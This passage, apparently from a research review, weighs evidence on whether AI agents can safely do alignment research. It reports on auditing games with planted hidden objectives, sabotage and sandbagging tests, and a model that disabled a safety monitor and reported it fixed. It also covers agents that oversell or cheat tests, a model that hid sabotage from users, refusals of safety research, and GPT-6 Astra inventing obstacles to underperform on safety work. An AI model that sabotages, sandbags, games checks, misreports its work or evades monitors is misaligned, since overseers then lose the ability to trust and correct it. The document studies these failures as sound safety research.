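A gap of two points on the index is also small, though that may be realistic for one step of bootstrapping. People had already named the ten failures and knew how to look for them. The more dangerous case is a stronger model with a fault that the weaker one doesn't know about or can't recognise.

### What should change a reader's mind

Agents can do this kind of work. Bootstrapping would be in serious trouble if they couldn't do even this, but many of its critics expected them to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about research without a score, where even honest agents could produce misleading safety assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that results this good had a probability of 0.9 if bootstrapping would work and 0.7 if it would fail. A reader who gave bootstrapping a 40% chance of working should then move to 46%. If the agents had failed, the same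 reader should have dropped to 18%.

Some future results, set out in the table, would be more informative.

| Test | Would count for bootstrapping | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a repaired model at length on other tasks, then test it again | Most of the safety gain remains | The old behaviour comes back |
| Another organisation repeats the studies with its own hidden tests | Gains of similar size | Gains mostly disappear, or winning methods turn out to have cheated |
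| A weaker model repairs a stronger one, and outsiders test for failures it was never told about | Those failures also become rarer | Only the listed failures improve, or the model has learned to recognise audits |
| Each attempt takes days instead of 30 minutes | Agents still make steady progress | Progress nearly stops while AI capabilities keep improving |

Developers now train their models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive reinforcement learning. A developer could apply the safety training last, but every later round of training would raise the same question.

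Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either study, although the code for both is public. So far, all the main results come from researchers working with one company, which used its own models as researchers, monitors and auditors.

The length of each attempt matters because the agents succeeded by trying many things. Five agents can make 150 half-hour attempts in a couple of days. If a failure shows up only after a model has worked on its own for two days, the same 150 attempts would take five agents 60 days. Chen and colleagues raise this problem, and worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

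The most important of these results would be a weaker model reducing unlisted failures in a stronger one, because a critic of bootstrapping has the least reason to expect it. If the probability of this result is 0.6 if bootstrapping works and 0.2 if it doesn't, then seeing it would raise the reader at 46% to 72%, and a negative result would lower them to 30%. Those numbers are justified only if the people who choose the unlisted failures keep them secret from both the weaker model and its developers.

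## Automated interpretability and auditing of models

A benchmark measures only failures that someone has already thought of. To find the rest, people have to examine the model itself. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. Auditing is the search for hidden problems in a model by any means, including talking to it, examining its training data and using interpretability tools.

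Bootstrapping needs both interpretability and auditing because a scheming AI doing alignment research would describe its work and aims just as a loyal one would. If auditors reliably caught models with bad aims, or if people could read those aims in a model's internal computation, the model's own account would matter much less. Human experts can't do all of this by hand. Anthropic reports that possible behaviours are already far too many and too complex for researchers to test manually, so it has been automating the search through them.

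### Finding a planted flaw

The simplest way to test an auditor is to give it a model with a flaw that the testers already know about. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

The target in the 2025 game, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, was a version of Claude that secretly tried to please its reward model, the model that scores replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how it was trained in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act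 on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. The auditors did worse in a second game that year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability.

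Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three such agents. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third investigated models freely and, according to a summary of the paper, won the hidden-objective game in only 13% of attempts.

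Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in a model with 70 billion parameters. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An audit runs as follows:

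1. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, receives a target and instructions to identify its planted behaviour.
2. It questions the target, and decides whether and how to use one extra tool that the researchers have given it.
3. It forms hypotheses from the replies and tests them with more questions.
4. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submits ten guesses.
5. Another model compares the guesses with the right answer. The audit succeeds if any of the ten is correct.

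Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that make the target continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that force the target's reply to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
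| Summaries of Petri conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which shifts the target's internal state towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to write the prompts. When agents had to write their own, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agents often neglected the tools. Bad tools made the audits worse. Honesty steering, for example, made target models claim faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

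Success also depended heavily on how the flaw was introduced into the model. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over chat alone.

These rates don't measure false alarms, since every target had a planted flaw and an agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Suppose such an auditor caught 58% of flawed models in practice and never flagged a sound one. A clean report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, in favour of the model being sound, and would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 70%. If the auditor caught only 22%, a clean report would raise confidence to 56%. Any false alarms would lower both figures.

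### Petri and the hunt for saboteurs

Petri, whose scores Chen and colleagues used in August, is the auditing tool Anthropic relies on most visibly. A researcher gives it a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating the environment, and a judge model scores the target's behavior. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

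Petri finds only what its seeds lead it towards. In *AuditBench* it used its default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries caught a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they caught a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents, because they spent their time on Petri's leads. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic. In May, the independent nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). That should make it easier for outsiders to trust the tool, though Anthropic still audits its own models.

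*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) is more relevant to bootstrapping than *AuditBench*, because it tested sound models as well as flawed ones and the flaw was sabotage of AI research. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless versions for comparison, then ran Petri on all five, which produced about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

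He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

On its own, Petri exposed only one of the three. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations almost every time, but that evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of pages. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A human working with the agent therefore did fairly well, but the agent did poorly by itself and will have to do much better before people can delegate audits to it.

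With only two harmless models, the experiment can't establish a false-alarm rate either. An auditor who wrongly accused 40% of sound models would still clear both 36% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues note that a subtler model could do slightly bad work that looks like honest error. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which their agents have not yet done effectively.

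### Reading activations

The best tools so far all work from outside the model. A capable scheming model controls what it says, so many researchers would prefer to read its activations, the lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results.

For several years, the leading tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". A person or another AI model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "criticism of government".

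In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features could help a detector spot harmful intent in kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. The features did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods also matched them at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%.

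These results are bad for the method, but they don't settle whether it helps auditors. A probe needs labelled examples of what it looks for, and an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent discover one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, up from 1. But even there, prompting with a helper model worked better than the internal evidence, leading to the discovery in 15 of 16 audits.

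### Explanations in plain language

Kantamneni moved on to a different approach as one of the lead authors of the 2026 paper with Fraser-Taliente. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

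fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This scoring doesn't require a human to judge what an activation means, and it may also offer some protection against a dishonest model. Leaving something out of a description usually makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the describing copy towards full descriptions, even though it starts with whatever aims the target has and might lie for the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this argument only tentatively. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a description could omit an intention that takes up little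 of the activation while barely lowering the score.

The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions matched the model's actual reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then replaced its rabbit rhyme, most often with "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. So the descriptions captured something that influenced what the model did.

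The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text on Korean historical records included a source that doesn't appear in the text. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims are more reliable when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check most claims about the model's internal processing.

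Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the reward-pleasing model from the 2025 game. Auditing agents with the new tool sometimes found the cause of its behaviour without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a software vendor's article, puts their success rate at 12–15%, compared with under 3% without the tool. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. The improvement is large in relative terms, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't clear a model to do research on its successor.

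In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on questions with known answers. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. It nearly always answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but could not report directly.

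They also found that a better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. All their test scores improved early in training, but those for book periods and for revealing the method behind a maths answer later fell while reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims reduced the number of false ones, but the descriptions became vague when they applied that reward throughout training.

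Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Bazzani and Mossing cite, report a more damaging result. They compared how well several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript. People want to read activations largely to predict what a model would do in untested situations, and on this evidence the tools don't yet improve those predictions.

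Some tools, called activation oracles, answer a researcher's questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that even a well-calibrated oracle can be confidently wrong, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

### Words the model is ready to say

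In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" identifies which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in an activation would alter the network's final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average gives a ranked list of words. Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the effect of one particular context.

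The lens often finds words for things not stated in the prompt or the reply. It picked up a bug in code the model was reading, and suspicion of search results that contained a hidden instruction. In a model trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". In one trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it found "reward" and "bias".

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. If that holds generally, a schemer could not easily plan without leaving traces in the workspace, which would help auditors greatly. But the lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and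 its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The two misbehaving models also had planted flaws, so the researchers knew which words would matter.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Nearly all of these success rates come from tests on models with flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models unrealistically easy to audit. Earlier work found that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely through them. The auditors also knew there was something to find, which they would not know when auditing a real model.

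The 2025 hidden-objective game showed this problem with sparse autoencoders. Agents succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the invented study, and failed with one whose data did not. The first may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching for incriminating documents. If so, it would not detect an aim that no document describes.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every fault. *AuditBench* models were specially trained not to confess their faults, but many natural faults aren't hidden. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. Descriptions of their activations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies, and later found such examples. An automated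 audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. When a rigged calculator returned 492, the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A separate method of tracing its computation confirmed that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that.

Auditing tools have already helped people find and explain two unplanted flaws that other evidence then confirmed. This deserves more weight than another win in an auditing game, but neither flaw was a goal the model was trying to hide. The objection remains strong for scheming, where researchers can be sure only of planted examples.

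Confidence in bootstrapping should rise substantially if an agent finds a serious, concealed flaw that nobody planted, and investigators independently confirm it. It should also rise if auditors use a model's activations to predict its behaviour before release, publish the predictions, and prove more accurate than people who saw only transcripts. Clean reports from a reliable auditor would also be evidence that a model is sound. If an auditor caught 90% of flawed models and accused 5% of sound ones, a clean report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, enough to raise a reader's confidence that the model is sound from 50% to about 90%. The 90% detection rate would have to hold for models that were trying to hide their flaws.

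The clearest bad sign would be interpretability and auditing tools becoming less accurate as models grow more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built autoencoders for three Claude models. The one for the most capable model, Opus 4.6, was the worst at reconstruction but the best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. The three autoencoders received different amounts of training, so these results don't establish a trend. A better experiment would plant the same flaws in a series of increasingly capable models, give each model the same training against confessing them, and give each audit the same budget. If the auditors' success rate fell steadily with capability and better auditing agents did not restore it, developers would be losing the ability to check their AI researchers while coming to depend on them.

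## Research agents on problems nobody can score

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments always had a score to raise, but much of the work that bootstrapping depends on can't be scored. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead to disaster even if every agent is honest.

### How honest research could mislead

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether somebody has done it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though hardly anyone could write down exact rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Physicists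 in the 19th century, for instance, widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

Many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise because nobody can directly measure what matters most. Benchmarks can show whether a model has become more capable, but researchers can't safely give it the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They therefore rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of deliberately flawed models, and have to judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine the results into an overall safety assessment. If ten reassuring papers share one mistaken assumption, researchers who treat them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

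Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, for five reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, which would tip off the model under test.
- Solutions for superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow.
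- Copies of one model share training and therefore blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that honest agents and careful humans could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. In most sciences, later experiments expose this kind of error, but developers might discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous system.

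The argument shows that loyal agents aren't enough, but not how often such errors would occur. AI agents' research is also easier to review in some ways, because people can read an agent's complete logs and have other agents repeat its experiments with little effort, which they can seldom do with a human colleague's work.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith hopes that automating the checkable research first will help people learn to judge the rest. He expects experimental alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research in those fields. Developers could then, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people find the mistakes. Developers could also keep recent events out of a model's training data and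 test whether they can get the model to forecast those events accurately.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge work by its contents alone. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove little. So when people can't judge an agent's research directly, they might still trust it based on how the agent behaves on work they can judge, or on what they find inside the model.

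Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will be enough. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will also learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training may not help, and the developers can check the agent's new designs only if they already know how to judge them.

The two sides disagree most about the safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that it is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He thinks people can probably do this for the first automated researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think combining the evidence is one of the tasks people are most likely to get wrong. Engineers make similar judgements about rockets and nuclear plants, which lends Carlsmith some support, but they understand the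 physics and can learn from past accidents.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised the related problem that a reader can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that, if the AI isn't scheming, this is much like asking it for a design that makes training more efficient, where nobody can be sure that it has suggested the best one. But a company that misses a better design only wastes some money, while a safety assessment that misses a danger could be fatal, a difference in stakes that Carlsmith notes in his essay.

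### Two questions that agents failed to answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, plus GPU credit, to write a publishable paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

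They rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem themselves. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

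The agents also had access to AI reviewers. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they should have. AI reviewers that could reliably recognise bad research would be good news for bootstrapping, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

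When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. They plan to test newer models on more papers, which matters because results like these go out of date quickly.

This is evidence against the agents' research ability, but it provides little evidence about whether they can fool people, because the papers fooled nobody. However, the graders had spent months on the same questions, and developers won't have graders like that for problems no human has solved. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

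Two projects can't justify a large change in confidence. Suppose failures like these had a probability of 0.70 if bootstrapping would eventually work and 0.85 if it wouldn't. The reader who was at 46% after the scored experiments should then drop to about 41%.

### Overselling

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

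Ryan Greenblatt reports a much worse experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit where he works. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects with little supervision. The models often skipped the hard parts, claimed to have finished, and played down problems in their work. In one case, several agents worked separately on the same problem, and one blatantly cheated. Another agent merged their solutions without clearly mentioning the cheating, but immediately admitted knowing about it when Greenblatt asked.

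AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups often fooled them. They sometimes missed cheating even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that kind of cheating. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have this effect. Greenblatt doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his projects.

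His account is one researcher's experience with older models, on tasks he chose partly because they were hard. But he isn't the only one to report such problems. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some business agents appeared to be lying about their work. Kirgis and colleagues may have seen less of this because they told their agents to check one another, or because they used a newer model. They also counted only deception as cheating, though some of their collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was a similar fault.

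The clearest measurements come from impossible coding tasks, where any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Models behave worse on harder tasks, so the rates for ordinary work should be lower. But these false claims are easy to catch, and nobody can measure the rate as accurately on research that people don't know how to judge.

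Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, within a year, the problems would be much rarer or at least no longer a major obstacle on tasks like his. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree. If overselling disappears only from work that people can check, confidence in bootstrapping should barely rise, because both sides expect that. Confidence should rise considerably if overselling also disappears from conceptual work, as judged by experts who examine that work at length.

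### Helping weaker judges

Scalable oversight means using AI assistance or structured procedures to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers have tested debate more than most other methods. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy is closer to a single agent handing over its research. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate, often because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

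The most relevant new result comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 507 human judges in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

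| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped human judges, but consultancy did not. Results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. The mixed results matter because bootstrapping would need AI judges to do most of the checking. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than chance. If judges were equally accurate whichever statement was true, one judge's verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or about 1.4. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

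Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

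These experiments don't yet answer Bowkis and colleagues. Debate works by breaking a claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide a single disputed point. In a safety assessment, even the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a flawed model reveals about a real one, may need expert judgement. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and current methods can't recombine them well.

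### Tests that would be more informative

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and reviewers on problems where somebody knows the answer but those being tested don't. They propose several versions of this test, three of which bear most directly on their argument.

In the first, agents work on research projects that were finished after the model's training cutoff. Kirgis and colleagues did something close to this, but measured whether the agents did good work. It would be more useful to also show the agents' papers to other specialists and count how many wrong conclusions they accept.

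In the second, non-experts use AI assistance to judge work that experts can already judge. The score could be how much of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts the assistance closes. Carro and colleagues didn't design their study this way, but if experts would have got every question right, debate closed (57.6 − 41.3) ÷ (100 − 41.3), or about 28% of the gap.

In the third test, one team has an agent hide errors in a body of papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of agents. This is the most direct test because it imitates the assessment that people would have to make. Only errors that unaided reviewers miss should count, as in Carlsmith's experiment with philosophical arguments. The pass mark has to be high, because reviewers who catch each serious error independently with probability 0.9 will catch all five errors in a safety assessment only 59% of the time.

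The thresholds below are suggestions, and the percentages are based on invented likelihood ratios. Each row starts from 41% confidence in bootstrapping, and scores between the two thresholds should change that confidence only slightly.

| Test | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished projects | Under 5% of the conclusions that specialists accept are wrong: rise to 65% | Over 25% are wrong: fall to 24% |
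| Non-experts against experts | AI assistance closes over 80% of the gap: rise to 58% | It closes under 30%: fall to 26% |
| Hidden errors | Reviewers catch at least 18 of 20, with few false alarms: rise to 78% | They catch fewer than 12: fall to 17% |

Reviewers' success at finding hidden errors would deserve less weight if the errors were all false statements. Reviewers also need to notice omissions, so the team hiding the errors should sometimes remove a necessary experiment or leave a known danger out of the safety assessment.

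## Sabotage tests and real incidents

An honest mistake and a deliberate one can look the same in a finished paper. An AI sabotages an assigned task if it deliberately spoils it. It sandbags if it deliberately performs below its ability, which can do the same harm less visibly.

The danger to bootstrapping depends on whether models tend to sabotage research, whether they are able to, and whether anybody would notice. As a rough formula:

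undetected sabotage = number of tasks × P(model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries) × P(nobody notices, if it succeeds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 100,000 research tasks, try to sabotage 0.2% of them, and succeed half the time. If people notice 60% of the successes, 40 go unnoticed. Even one of these could matter a great deal if it spoiled a test of the next model, though all 40 might do little harm if they affected only routine code.

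Developers can't yet count on noticing sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors barely beat chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. The saboteur was a human expert standing in for a future model, so the result applies more to the agents that bootstrapping would use later than to today's. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September and, according to the newsletter Transformer, wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". For now, bootstrapping therefore depends heavily on models not tending to sabotage research.

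### Tests for sabotage of safety research

The most relevant tests of whether models tend to sabotage safety research come from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers four Claude models. Each model played a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the results threatened the model's continued operation. An earlier version, described in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), shows how this variation can help identify a motive. If a model sabotaged research on its own replacement but not the same research on another model, self-preservation would be a likely motive. Other AI models graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the grades.

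None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but these turned out to be grading errors. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero cases in 297 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, because a model that sabotages 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of the 297. A developer whose agents run hundreds of thousands of research tasks would want a much lower limit.

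A second test started each model partway through a task in which the earlier reasoning and actions were part of a sabotage attempt. The model could correct the problem, ignore it or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Sabotaged unprompted | Actively continued sabotage | Hid it from the user, among cases where it continued and the history included reasoning about sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% | 5–8% |
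| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | – |

This is less direct evidence, since a model seldom starts halfway through somebody else's sabotage. But that could happen if one agent took over another's work, as agents would constantly do in bootstrapping. The 65% is the most worrying figure in the table. In those cases Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage and then presented its work as harmless, and UK AISI doesn't know why it did so much more often than the other models. The zero for Opus 4.7 suggests that the behaviour doesn't simply increase with each new model.

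*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), which reports the first round of these tests, also found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. By April, refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models. This drop may not be plain progress, because a model that is reluctant to do a task could also do it badly without saying so, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

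### A model that does worse on safety research

OpenAI reported on 4 November that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

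OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks in which the code did the same thing and only the names, comments and documentation differed, as the Chinese news site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist for the capabilities version and 10% for the safety version. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, showed essentially no gap.

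OpenAI looked for the cause by excluding more and more runs:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap between capabilities and safety versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

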